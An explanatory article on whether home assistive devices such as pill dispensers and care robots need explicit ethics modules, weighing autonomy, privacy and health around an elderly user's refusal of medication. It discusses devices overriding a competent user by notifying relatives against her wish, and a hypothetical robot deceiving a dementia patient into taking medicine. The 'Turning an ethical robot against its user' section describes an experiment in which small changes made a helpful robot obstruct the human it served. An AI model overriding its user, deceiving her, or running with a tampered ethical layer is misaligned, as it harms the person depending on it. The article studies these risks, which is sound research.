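# Ethics modules in personal assistive systems: whether a device should carry explicit ethical rules about its user, and how

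## What an ethics module in an assistive device is

An ethics module is the part of a device that represents ethical rules or values explicitly and uses them to choose or block actions. Personal assistive systems are machines and programs that remind, monitor, advise or act for one person, usually at home and because age, illness or disability has made some daily task harder. Examples include medication dispensers, care robots and voice assistants. These devices work close to a person's body, habits and family, where her health, her privacy and her wish to run her own life can conflict. Researchers in machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science, study how a machine might handle such conflicts.

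Suppose an 82-year-old woman of sound mind lives alone and has a device that reminds her to take a tablet each evening. One evening she declines the tablet and asks the device not to tell her daughter. The device can accept her refusal and do nothing more, remind her again at once or in an hour, warn her, for instance of what a missed dose may do, or notify someone. Notification means telling a relative, carer, clinician or emergency service something about the user. If the device tells the daughter anyway, that is an override, meaning the device acts against what its user now says.

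In a presentation posted by the research-network consortium Internet2 (2017), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson gave an eldercare robot much the same set of actions. It can remind, warn, notify, charge its battery, engage the patient and look for a task. It has no separate action for accepting a refusal, but in effect it accepts one by going on to something else. A table scores each action in one situation against seven duties. On respect for autonomy, reminding scores 0, warning −1 and notifying −2. The order matters more than the exact numbers, since the options plainly differ in how far they intrude.

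The woman has also made two requests, and the device could grant either one without the other. It could accept that she will not take the tablet but still tell her doctor, or it could keep reminding her all evening and tell no one.

### From stories to prototypes

Rules for machines first appeared in fiction. Isaac Asimov, who began writing his robot stories in 1940, gave his robots three laws: a robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) opened with these stories and is the source of the term "machine ethics". A research community took longer to form. In 2005 a symposium of the main American association for artificial intelligence brought computer scientists and philosophers together on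 the subject, and *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) summarised its work. Care was among the early applications. With Chris Armen, the Andersons built Jeremy, an advice program that added up the pleasure and suffering each action would cause. Christopher Cloos proposed the Utilibot, a home robot that would track its user's pulse, blood pressure and other signs and choose the action that best served her health. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) describes both. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) presented an eldercare system that decides when to remind a patient about medication and when to contact an overseer.

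### Moor's four kinds of agent

Much of the vocabulary in this literature comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sorts agents by how ethics enters their behaviour.

An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An alarm clock the woman sets for her tablet would be another example, because she may miss a dose if it stops, even though nothing in the clock concerns ethics. Such a machine's effects can also turn from good to bad. Moor imagines a program with the millennium bug, harmless until 2000 and harmful afterwards. A pill timer that mishandled the change to summer time would fail in the same way on a smaller scale.

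An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Moor gives the example of cash machines, which check that the money is available and often limit daily withdrawals. A locked pill dispenser that releases one dose and stays shut until the next is due is also an implicit ethical agent, because its designers used the lock to prevent overdose. The dispenser has no representation of harm and compares nothing, so it stays shut even if the user has dropped the tablet down the sink.

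An ethics module is the component meant to make a device an explicit ethical agent, which can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor describes such agents as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. In the woman's home, the device would represent in some form her right to refuse, the benefit of the tablet and the harm a missed dose might cause, and would use these to compare its options.

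Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for mental states that are about something). Moor's main example is a normal adult human. A human carer who brings the woman her tablet is therefore a full ethical agent, but no assistive device is.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that one machine can be of several kinds at once and that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. He also says that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. This makes it hard to classify a language-model assistant, whose behaviour comes mainly from a trained large language model, with no separately programmed ethics module. Such an assistant may discuss the woman's refusal sensibly and so act as if it had principles. On a stricter reading, an explicit ethical agent must represent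 the ethical considerations and decide by them, and talking fluently about autonomy doesn't show that the assistant does either. The stricter reading is more useful to a designer, who has to know what in the device produces the decision. The typology is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

### Agency without responsibility

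For Misselhorn, calling a device an agent does not imply that it could take the blame for what it does. In her account, an explicit moral agent is an agent in the same sense as a chess program. A chess program represents the position and the permissible moves and picks a promising one, and a moral agent likewise represents the options in a situation and chooses among them by moral criteria. Programmers could not prescribe each move of a strong chess program, because it plays better than they do. This lack of foreseeability and control is one of her reasons for treating such systems as agents in their own right.

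The device's agency is only functional, however. Its moral reasoning is information processing. It follows the norms that people have given it and cannot reflect on or challenge them. It also lacks consciousness and free will, and Misselhorn concludes that it cannot bear responsibility. Even its standing as a moral agent depends on human purposes and interpretations, much as a chatbot's sentence about apples means something only because people already talk about apples.

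The chess comparison suits some assistive devices better than others. An article in the student magazine Yale Scientific, drawing on the ethicist Wendell Wallach, gives a patient's refusal of medication as an example of a situation that a robot's designers can anticipate and program for directly. With one tablet and four options, a designer could probably list every outcome, so unpredictability is little reason to call the device an agent. It is more of a reason when the device learns from its user or handles open conversation. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker "agents" are not agents at all.

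The choice of word makes little difference to the woman and her daughter. If the tablet mattered and the device did nothing about the refusal, punishing the device would be pointless. Moor suggests that people can hold it causally responsible, meaning that they trace the harm to a malfunction and repair the device. Any further responsibility for the harm would have to fall on the people who designed the device, sold it, set it up or agreed to supervise it.

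Moor also points out that even if a robot were competent to decide what someone should eat at her next meal, she would, with good reason, prefer to decide for herself. Similarly, a device might estimate the medical stakes of a missed dose better than the woman does, but its accuracy does not settle whether the decision is the device's to make.

### The duties in conflict

Many designers of ethics modules describe such conflicts in terms of prima facie duties, an idea the philosopher W. D. Ross worked out in 1930. A prima facie duty counts in favour of an action, but another duty can outweigh it. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' article in Scientific American, uses promises as an example. People should generally keep them, but should break a trivial one if doing so prevents much harm.

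Three of these duties, all familiar from medical ethics, apply to the woman's refusal. Under respect for autonomy, the device should leave an adult's decisions about her own life to her. Under beneficence, it should promote her good, which here is the benefit she gets from the tablet. Under nonmaleficence, it should not harm her, and the Andersons extend this to preventing the harm that may follow from a missed dose. How far beneficence and nonmaleficence differ in practice depends on the drug. She would lose a small benefit at most by skipping a vitamin pill, but skipping a drug against blood clots could injure her.

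A device can fail to respect a user's autonomy without forcing her to do anything. The Andersons count reminding a patient too often, or notifying an overseer too soon, as possible violations. The woman's request about her daughter also concerns privacy, which is not listed separately among the three duties. Misselhorn holds that privacy is arguably constitutive of autonomy. If so, the device can treat the request as a matter of autonomy. A designer might still list privacy separately, since a user can care a lot about who knows of her refusals but little about how often the device repeats itself.

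Asimov's laws do not allow this kind of weighing, because their fixed order always puts preventing harm before obeying. A robot following them could not accept any refusal that might hurt the woman, and it could no longer follow her instruction about the daughter once silence carried a risk. Moor sees the same difficulty when he writes that a robot assistant might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because plans tend to involve some risk. Prima facie duties avoid that result, but the designer still needs a method for deciding which duty prevails.

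Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for their own good. Telling the daughter so that she will press her mother to take the tablet would be paternalistic, even if the designer meant well.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it has to be made. The woman has this capacity for the decision about her tablet. Another user might have it for a tablet but not for selling a house, or in the morning but not at night.

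### Giving a machine values

In *Artificial morality* (2005), Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to building moral capacities into machines. Each approach combines a view of what moral judgement is with a way of designing software.

In a top-down approach, developers write moral principles into the software as rules, and the device derives its actions from them. Misselhorn gives the form of the inference: an action is wrong if and only if it has a certain feature; this action has that feature; therefore this action is wrong. The woman's device might have a rule that it is wrong to disclose a competent adult's health information against her wish. Telling the daughter about the tablet would be such a disclosure and therefore wrong. Because the device always acts on its conclusions, it would not send the message.

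Most of the difficulty is in applying a rule to a particular case. The software has to recognise that "don't go bothering my daughter with this" expresses a wish about health information. The rule itself probably needs an exception for emergencies, and someone has to define an emergency. For rules about consequences, someone has to decide how far ahead the device should predict, and rules about duties may require logical inferences that a program cannot always complete. Misselhorn accepts that a general moral problem solver may be impossible, but thinks a system with principles made for a single domain may be feasible.

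In bottom-up approaches, developers collect human judgements about particular cases, such as whether to accept a user's refusal or call a doctor, and train a system, for example a neural network, to extend the pattern to new situations. The method fits moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not consist in applying strict principles. Misselhorn doubts that the method suits care on its own. Because the learning is opaque, developers can hardly tell when the device has learned enough or predict how it will treat a user who depends on it. The device also cannot readily show the user the moral basis for its actions.

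In a hybrid approach, developers fix a framework of values in advance, and the device learns to adapt it to particular contexts. The woman's device might arrive with the three duties in place and learn over some months how much weight she gives to each. It would then have a value profile, which is a model of the values its user holds and how she ranks them.

Some systems combine top-down and bottom-up methods. The Andersons' program derived its principle from example cases while the robot was still being designed, and the finished robot applied that principle from the top down. A language-model assistant is mostly bottom-up because most of its behaviour comes from training, but its developers commonly add written instructions.

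### The range of devices

Automatic pill dispensers, watches and pendants that detect falls, and smart speakers that read out reminders are ordinary consumer products. General language-model assistants such as ChatGPT are too, and a user can ask them about a missed dose whether or not their makers designed them for care.

Socially assistive robots help mainly through conversation and prompting. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports research on such robots for people with mild cognitive impairment. This condition, a decline beyond that of normal ageing, affects nearly 22 per cent of people aged 65 and over in the United States. The robots' intended tasks include scheduling medication reminders and safety checks. These users' capacity to make a given decision may be in doubt, which matters to a designer and distinguishes them from the woman of 82.

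The most ambitious device is the robot butler. Misselhorn writes that people expect it to provide medication, food and drink and remind the user to take them, help her sit up and move from bed to living room, help her wash, react if she falls or stops moving, and offer therapy and entertainment. To do this, it needs a body with motor skills, a way to see and hear, and command of ordinary language. In January 2024 Misselhorn wrote that no such machine was on the market, though several prototypes existed. Home robotics changes quickly, so anyone choosing hardware in late 2026 should check whether this is still true.

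The explicit ethics modules in these accounts come from research. Jeremy displayed advice on a screen for its user to act on. The Utilibot was a project for a robot. The Andersons went further and put their principle into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could walk to a patient, bring the medication and e-mail an overseer, but it chose among only a few actions.

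A device's physical capabilities also limit the options it has to weigh. A dispenser without a network connection cannot notify anyone, so it has no decision to make about the woman's request concerning her daughter. A language-model assistant can write to the daughter only if someone has connected it to a mail or telephone service. A designer who adds such a connection for emergencies also makes it possible for the device to break the woman's confidence when there is no emergency.

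## Deciding whether the device needs explicit ethical rules

Many assistive devices are useful without an ethics module. A designer needs good reasons to add one, because the designer must then write and test ethical rules, and the machine gains some influence over what happens when its user refuses something or confides in it.

### The case for explicit rules

The usual argument starts from the device's purpose. In Misselhorn's version, a device can help people who need care stay in their own homes only if no human carer has to supervise and control it constantly.

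The next premise is that a device working alone will encounter conflicts between values. When the 82-year-old woman declines her tablet, nobody else is in the house, and anything the device does next, including nothing, favours either her wish or her health.

Defenders then add that the device should settle such conflicts transparently. Misselhorn holds that it is not enough for an autonomous system to behave morally if the moral basis of its decisions is not also transparent. Written rules make this transparency possible because the woman, her doctor or a regulator can read a rule, ask the designer to justify it and object if the justification is poor. Defenders conclude that the device should carry explicit ethical rules.

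The premises do not fully support this conclusion. A dispenser that always calls the doctor after three refusals also settles the conflict, and its rule is easier to read than any scheme for weighing duties. Transparency is therefore a reason to prefer written rules to behaviour learned from examples, but not to prefer an ethics module to a fixed response. A defender of ethics modules must also argue that the right response varies from case to case in ways that a fixed one cannot follow. Misselhorn makes this point when she compares the Andersons' EthEl with more rigid reminder devices. EthEl takes account of how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, so it should remind and notify neither too often nor too rarely.

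In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Adam Poulsen argues that a care robot should be able to adapt to each patient's values, because good care depends on decisions that carer and patient make together on the spot. Misselhorn's moral avatar, a care system that acts as an extension of its user's own moral character, is based on a similar idea. Poulsen would still limit the robot's moral choices to predetermined situations and rule them out wherever they could interfere with safety or the robot's core task, as they might in surgery.

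Poulsen also thinks that a worldwide shortage of carers will make such robots necessary. Misselhorn is less sure, and suggests that rich countries could let more care workers immigrate, which would weaken the claim that societies must automate care. The premise about supervision is easier to defend as a claim about particular people, because some of them would rather live at home with a device than move somewhere with staff.

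### The critics and the reply

Much of the later debate responds to *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), which argues that none of the reasons machine ethicists had offered for making such agents justified the project. The paper defines an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without real-time input from its user, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. A care device that acts on the conclusions of its own ethics module would count. *Making Moral Machines*, by the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan, replies to each of its points.

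Machine ethicists have often claimed that moral reasoning in robots is inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots are entering these places, but they distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but its trainers make sure that it is safe and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also give the example of Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on Corti, but the operator makes the decisions. They add that if every machine able to harm someone needed moral reasoning, and harm included the misuse of personal data, televisions and kettles would need it too.

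Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs no ethics, but argue that some machines do. They also argue that a human can stay in charge in the case of Corti. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the collective reply, thinks that whether a machine needs ethics depends on its task. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, a machine that does it unsupervised also takes on a moral role. For example, a home carer who hears "not tonight" has to judge whether to insist. If a device takes over her visits, either the device makes that judgement or its designer has made it in advance.

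Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that engineers have always dealt with dangerous products by limiting where people use them or by adding safety features, such as sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers. If the aim is to prevent injury, they say, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe. Calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

Formosa and Ryan answer that safety alone is not enough to guide a machine when doing nothing would allow harm, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with a different value. In their example of a conflict between values, a patient refuses medicine, and a robot that aims only at safety might try to make sure she always takes it, ignoring her autonomy. They add that a machine needs to judge for itself only where passing the judgement to a human is impossible, too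 slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

When the woman refuses, she is competent to decide for herself, so the device could defer to her even if its own estimate favoured a different decision. A designer can produce that behaviour with one fixed instruction to stop when she says no. The refusal example shows that safety should not be the device's only aim, but it does not show that the device must weigh anything. Weighing becomes necessary when the designer wants exceptions to that instruction, for instance for a drug against blood clots, or when the user's request affects other people, as her request about her daughter does.

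Some machine ethicists expect that moral competence will make the public trust robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people would be trusting the algorithm, its designer or the process of development. They also find it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable when arguing that they need ethics, but trustworthy when selling them to the public. Formosa and Ryan concede that trust counts neither for nor against these machines in general. A robot with ethical rules might deserve less trust, since its designers could let it deceive a patient with dementia into taking her medicine. However, van Wynsberghe and Robbins also want an algorithm's workings and the decisions behind it open to scrutiny if developers ask people to trust it, which supports writing the rules down.

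**Preventing misuse.** Another proposal is that a robot should judge its user's requests so that nobody can use it for bad ends. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an elderly person asking a robot for a fourth glass of wine, where it is unclear whether fetching it would be misuse or ordinary good service. They also describe a car with a breath-alcohol lock that will not start for a woman who has been drinking and is fleeing a violent partner. Formosa and Ryan reply that a simple lock cannot take her danger into account, whereas a machine with ethical rules might. They think a robot should respect the request for wine, as a relative usually would. Their answer is sensible, but it reverses the original purpose of the rules, which was to restrict the user. In a private home, ethical rules are better used to stop the device from interfering too much.

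Machines might reason better than people about moral questions, because they do not tire and might apply a principle more consistently. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this claim assumes a known standard of moral truth, and that good moral judgement may require emotion. Formosa and Ryan defend the claim with the example of a self-driving car a split second before a crash, when a human driver can only react by instinct but the car could take moral considerations into account. This defence has little relevance to the tablet, because the woman has all evening to think. Both sides also take seriously the worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan advise particular caution in care work, where carers exercise important moral skills.

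**Understanding morality.** Building such machines may teach researchers something about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt it, because people do not reason by ethical theory alone. Formosa and Ryan point to the Andersons, who believe their software uncovered a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Even if the Andersons are right, researchers can learn such things in a laboratory, without putting a device in anyone's home. Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, says in the collective reply that he values the research but remains sceptical about using the machines in the real world.

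Two further objections fall outside this list. The first is that if a device makes some decisions on its own, perhaps nobody is fully responsible for them. Formosa and Ryan compare the device's owner to a dog owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it, and suggest that regulation could fill the gap in responsibility. The second objection comes from virtue ethics. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that artificial agents lack the lived experience needed to act for the right reasons, so even behaviour indistinguishable from a virtuous person's would not make them moral agents. A designer can accept this, because a device can keep the woman's confidence, as she needs it to, without being virtuous.

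The two sides differ most over what should happen next. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills, while Formosa and Ryan want responsible development to continue in suitable contexts. For assistive devices, the premises about unsupervised work and conflicting values still hold. So does the premise that stated rules can be inspected, though this is also true of simple rules. But the critics are right that these premises don't establish a general need for moral reasoning in machines that work near people. A designer has to show that a particular device needs it and that a simpler approach wouldn't be enough.

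### Narrower tasks and fixed responses

The simplest alternative is to give the device less to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the example of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. Its designers may not know its next move, but this causes no moral problem because the program only plays Go. Robbins later developed the idea under the name "envelopment", which Formosa and Ryan explain with a dishwasher. The machine washes dishes inside a closed box, so it cannot hit anyone, as a humanoid robot at the sink might. A system is enveloped when its engineers know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. Formosa and Ryan object that nobody can put barricades around a care robot, and that strict limits would deprive people of many of its benefits. This objection hardly applies to a pill dispenser, which is already a box.

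Within a narrow task, a designer can also choose a safe fixed response. The device might sound one medication reminder, accept a refusal and keep no record that anyone else can see. This is still a value judgement, because it puts the user's wish ahead of her health for every drug and every user. That is easy to defend for vitamins, but the designer might want to add a second fixed step, a reminder with a plain warning, for a drug that protects against blood clots. A way of weighing duties becomes simpler than a list of responses only when such exceptions multiply and begin to conflict.

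Tasks that involve conversation are harder to narrow than they look. In *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, London, Razin and colleagues consider an assistant that summarizes a conversation so that its user need not remember everything. Their imagined user, Ann, is in her seventies and is seeing her doctor, who suspects type 2 diabetes. The doctor orders tests, says that Ann may need an eye specialist, and brings up the sweets they have often discussed. Ann answers, "If you think it will help, what do I have to lose?"

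With that question Ann agrees to see a dietitian. Neither of them has mentioned a dietitian during this visit, but the doctor has been recommending one for several appointments and understands what she means. A summary of what they literally said would include the tests and the eye specialist but omit Ann's commitment. A human companion who had missed the earlier visits would probably notice that the two were referring to something and ask about it. London and colleagues call the assistant's failure a lack of moral discernment, meaning that an agent misses a morally relevant feature of a situation or its importance. Ann relies on the assistant to remember such things, so the omission could lead her to break her commitment and miss help with her diet.

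Scheduling raises the same difficulty. In a second example, Ann plans breakfast with her daughter before an appointment that requires a twelve-hour fast. The two events do not overlap, so a calendar that checks only for double bookings would not flag the conflict.

London and colleagues published this in early 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since. A current assistant might well recognise Ann's question as a yes, but without a record of the earlier visits it could not know what she had agreed to. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't measure how often assistants fail this way, but it shows that a proactive device, one that acts without waiting for a command, can take on morally important work that its designer thought of as clerical. For the 82-year-old woman, a daily summary that her daughter can also read would betray her confidence just as a message about the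 tablet would.

The example also shows a limit of explicit rules, since a rule about keeping commitments cannot help Ann if the assistant has not noticed that she made one.

### Leaving the decisions to people

A designer might instead leave every decision to a human who operates the device remotely. If the woman is the operator, her autonomy seems secure, because the device moves only when she tells it to. Misselhorn replies that such a device could not do one of the main things people want from it, which is to remind its user to take her medicine when she is about to forget. The user would have to remember the medicine to ask for the reminder.

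This is a good objection to operating everything remotely, but it does not show that the device needs moral reasoning, since an alarm clock can also remind someone who has forgotten. A designer could let the device start reminders by itself and leave the more contentious steps to a person. In the collective reply, the Andersons themselves recommend keeping humans involved where people disagree about the ethics.

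The person might be a remote carer, but someone would then have to be available every evening, which brings back the supervision the device was supposed to make unnecessary. The carer would also learn about whatever they were asked to decide. If the daughter answers the device's queries, asking her about the refused tablet would tell her what her mother asked the device not to disclose. Using a professional call centre would avoid telling the daughter, but a stranger would still learn of the refusal.

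Asking the user to check the device's work also burdens her. London and colleagues accept that an assistant could discuss its understanding of events with her and let her correct mistakes. They warn that the assistant is worth having only if she does not need to supervise it closely, and the people who would gain most from it often have declining memory or attention. The woman of 82 could manage a brief question about her wishes, but ten questions a day would probably lead her to switch the device off.

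### A companion that explains

In *A moral companion*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) argues that the central ethical task of artificial intelligence is to explain ethical decisions rather than make them. He argues that people do not usually calculate from rules or consequences before they act, and that their real motives are often hidden from them. Systems that learn from data are similarly opaque, so he concludes that both people and these systems need something alongside them that can explain what they did.

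Wilks calls this separate program an orthosis, a medical term for an external support such as a brace, as opposed to a prosthesis, which replaces a missing part. It works alongside a person or a machine and looks for the best explanation of their behaviour in terms of rules, causes and outcomes. He compares it to a court of law, which explains bad actions through motives and desires as well as punishing them. He combines it with his earlier idea of the Companion, an agent that talks with its owner over many years and learns her habits, preferences and history. She might consult the Companion to understand why she acted as she did.

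The explaining program is attractive for an assistive device because it need not control anything. It could tell the woman why her dispenser kept sounding after she had refused, or help her work out why she keeps refusing. But an explanation normally comes after the act. If the device has already told her daughter, explaining its reasons well does not undo the disclosure. Because the orthosis is separate from the system it explains, it may also give a plausible explanation that differs from the real cause. A Companion that has heard years of confidences also holds the kind of information that the woman wants to protect. Wilks does not claim that explanation makes ethical decision-making unnecessary, and he thinks machines capable of it are possible. His proposal is most useful as an addition to a device whose decisions come from opaque learning.

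### Turning an ethical robot against its user

Explicit ethical rules also create a security risk. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated it in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two Nao robots, the model that the Andersons had used. One robot stood in for a human and the other was its assistant. They played a version of the shell game, in which a player must guess which cup hides a ball, with two marked positions on the floor instead of cups. Moving to the correct position counted as a reward and moving to the wrong one as a penalty. The experimenters told the assistant which position was correct, while the "human" set off towards one without knowing.

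The assistant had what Vanderelst and Winfield call an ethical layer, a program that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controls. About once a second, the layer considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either position, or pointing to either position. It inferred the human's destination from her direction of movement, then predicted where each action would leave both robots. In its original form, the layer rated these outcomes by how well the human would do. When she headed for the correct position, the assistant left her alone. When she headed for the wrong one, it waved and pointed her to the other.

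The researchers then made a very small change to how the program rated outcomes, and the assistant became competitive. It went to the rewarded position itself, whatever the human was doing, and could block her way. Another small change made it aggressive, so that it directed her away from the correct position and did nothing when she was already going wrong. Each behaviour appeared in three repetitions from each starting choice.

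Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because helping someone and harming her require the same ability to predict what she will do. The experiment shows that such a change is possible in one simple design. It cannot show how often attackers would attempt it, or whether a real person would be fooled, since the "human" was a robot that followed any pointing arm. Even without ethical rules, a shopping assistant with a detailed model of its user could manipulate her. But Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit rules add another weakness by concentrating control over the robot's behaviour in a few places that an attacker can target.

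The earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), also called *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, still advocated ethical robots and asked for legislation to prevent misuse. By 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots at all. They discuss dishonest manufacturers, badly chosen settings and hacking, which they consider the most serious risk. Possible defences include strong encryption and checking the rules against a secure server, with the robot operating without explicit ethics if the check fails. If a care device's rules were what kept it from contacting the daughter, this fallback should also switch off its messages to her.

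### Four questions for a designer

These arguments suggest four questions that a designer should ask separately about each function of a device, because one device may remind, lift, record and send messages.

1. Does the device act unsupervised? If a person approves each act, the ethical decision can stay with that person.
2. Do values conflict? If they do not, safe and reliable design is enough.
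3. Can someone undo the act? If so, a simple default with easy correction, meaning that the user can stop, reverse or change what the device does, may be sufficient.
4. Who besides the user is affected? If others are, her say-so may not settle the matter.

The case for explicit rules is strong when a device acts alone, values conflict, and the act is irreversible or affects other people. Even then, the designer can leave the function out. The questions do not produce a score, and someone still has to judge how serious a conflict is.

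| | Pill dispenser without a network connection | Care robot that can send messages | Language-model assistant with access to e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts unsupervised? | Yes, on a timer | Yes, for much of the day | Yes, if it can send without approval |
| Do values conflict? | Occasionally, when she refuses a dose or wants one early | Often, between health, autonomy and privacy | Often, and in ways that are hard to list beforehand |
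| Can someone undo the act? | A reminder, yes; an extra dose, no | A reminder, yes; a message or an injury, no | Advice, if she has not yet acted on it; a sent message, no |
| Who else is affected? | Almost nobody | Family, clinicians, visitors | Anyone it can write to or about |

The dispenser does not need an ethics module. A lock prevents the extra dose, and a fixed instruction silences the device after the user declines a tablet. If the manufacturer adds an automatic alert to relatives, however, the dispenser could disclose information that cannot be taken back, so the designer would need at least a written rule about when it may send an alert.

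The care robot needs explicit rules for some of its functions, such as deciding how long to keep reminding the woman to take her drug and whether to tell anyone that she refused. Those decisions depend on the drug, her wishes and other people's claims. But Poulsen's warning about surgical robots applies when the robot lifts her out of a chair, so the designer should rely on safe mechanics and a stop button for that task and not let ethical calculations interrupt the movement.

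The language-model assistant is the hardest to assess because its tasks have no clear boundary. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, examine a requirement that designers state the domain in which a system may act and its duties there. They find it unclear who should decide the size of the domain or the duties for a general personal assistant. A designer can reduce this problem by applying the four questions to each tool the assistant can use. If it can only talk to the woman about her tablet, she can ignore or question what it tells her, though bad medical advice could still hurt her. If it can also e-mail her daughter, the designer should require the woman's approval for each message or put explicit rules on sending. Developers can also train rules into the model, but a separate check on outgoing messages is easier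 to inspect.

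## Choosing whose values the rules express

A designer who has decided that a device needs explicit rules must still decide who should set them. When the woman declines her pill, an ethicist might let the device message her doctor if the drug is important. Her daughter might want to know about every missed dose, while the woman might not want her daughter told at all. Ethics experts, lawmakers, the general public, the people involved in her care and the woman herself all have some claim to set the rule.

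### Ethics experts

In the Andersons' method, an ethicist judges which features of a situation matter, how far each action fulfils or violates a duty, and which action is better. Software then generalises from these judgements. The duties come from Ross, but Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, points out that he drew them from the intuitions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", not from those of a profession.

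There is a reasonable case for basing the rules on experts' values. People who teach medical ethics know the standard cases, and they are more likely than an engineer to notice that two rules conflict or that a refusal given in fear differs from a considered one. The method also requires only limited input from them. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the software as learning only from cases with a consensus on the relevant features, the strength of the duties and the better action.

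Misselhorn asks how many experts a designer would need and what distinguishes an ethics expert from anyone else who has to make moral decisions. Her main objection comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to explain why careful people arguing in good faith still disagree about morality. He called the causes the burdens of judgment, and Misselhorn lists six.

All six sources of disagreement apply to the missed tablet. The evidence is complex, since trials may show a drug's average benefit but not what one missed dose will do to one 82-year-old woman. Two doctors who agree on the evidence may still weigh the risk differently. Moral concepts such as harm are vague, and people could dispute whether a restless night counts as harm. Experience also shapes judgement, so a nurse who has looked after many stroke patients may worry more about a missed dose than a man who watched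 his mother spend her last years under constant supervision. Some moral considerations conflict, such as keeping a confidence and preventing an injury. Finally, people often have to give up some of one value to realise another, and no device can give the woman both complete privacy and the earliest possible help.

Rawls concluded that perfectly rational people can reach different answers to moral questions, which he called reasonable pluralism. He did not conclude that these questions have no right answers. Misselhorn infers that people have a moral right to make their own moral decisions. She thinks this right has special weight in care when a situation mainly affects the person receiving care and other people's claims are secondary. Experts would be treating the woman paternalistically if they alone determined what matters in her care and what the device should do for her.

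Reasonable disagreement alone does not explain why the woman's view should prevail, because neither she nor an expert can claim to hold the only defensible view. The reason Sorell and Draper (2014) offer in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* is that she is an adult with her own life to lead. They compare an older person with a middle-aged man who depends on his daughter for meals and laundry. His family may disapprove of his relationships, but their disapproval does not normally decide what he should do. They argue that an older person has the same right to make her own mistakes and take the consequences, unless she is cognitively impaired.

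With that premise, the argument holds even if the panel is unanimous. A cardiologist knows far more about the woman's heart than she does and still needs her consent, and an ethicist has no more authority over her than the cardiologist does. Experts can still advise a designer that a set of rules ignores privacy or treats similar refusals differently, and Misselhorn herself wants ethicists to take part in discussions with older people.

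### Law and public opinion

A designer has to follow the law in any case, and lawmakers have a public authority that a panel of ethicists lacks. Many legal systems already allow a competent adult to refuse medicine and restrict who may see her health records. However, a statute is unlikely to specify whether a device should remind her twice or five times, and people expect more of a good carer than legal compliance. If the designer adds no rules beyond the law, the factory settings will determine how the device handles these matters.

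Public opinion might help settle trade-offs that expert committees leave open. Awad and colleagues give the example of a German committee that started work on guidelines for automated vehicles in 2016. It firmly prohibited distinguishing between people by age or gender, which few would dispute, but it was vague about harder trade-offs, such as how to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians. Awad and colleagues find this understandable, because choosing between two defensible sides is a large responsibility for a few experts. They propose that researchers write short scenarios in which values conflict, collect the public's choices, and use software to extract a principle that can guide a machine and also serve as a readable policy.

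One of their examples is a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medicine. They imagine a principle that would have the robot notify a doctor if accepting the refusal would cause the patient any harm or lose her a substantial benefit. Under that principle, the woman's device would report her whenever skipping a tablet harmed her at all, however firmly she objected. The principle is only an illustration, though. The real public judgements they used came from the Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for automated vehicles, and those judgements are not evidence of what people want from a device in the home.

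Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the public can be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority can impose its interests on a minority. They reply that well-designed experiments and clear explanations can help people contribute sensibly. This is a fair answer to bias and ignorance, though poll results also vary with the wording and order of the questions. It does not help a minority that understands the question and disagrees with the majority. Misselhorn objects that adding public opinion to expert opinion would leave care just as paternalistic, with a majority now supporting the experts.

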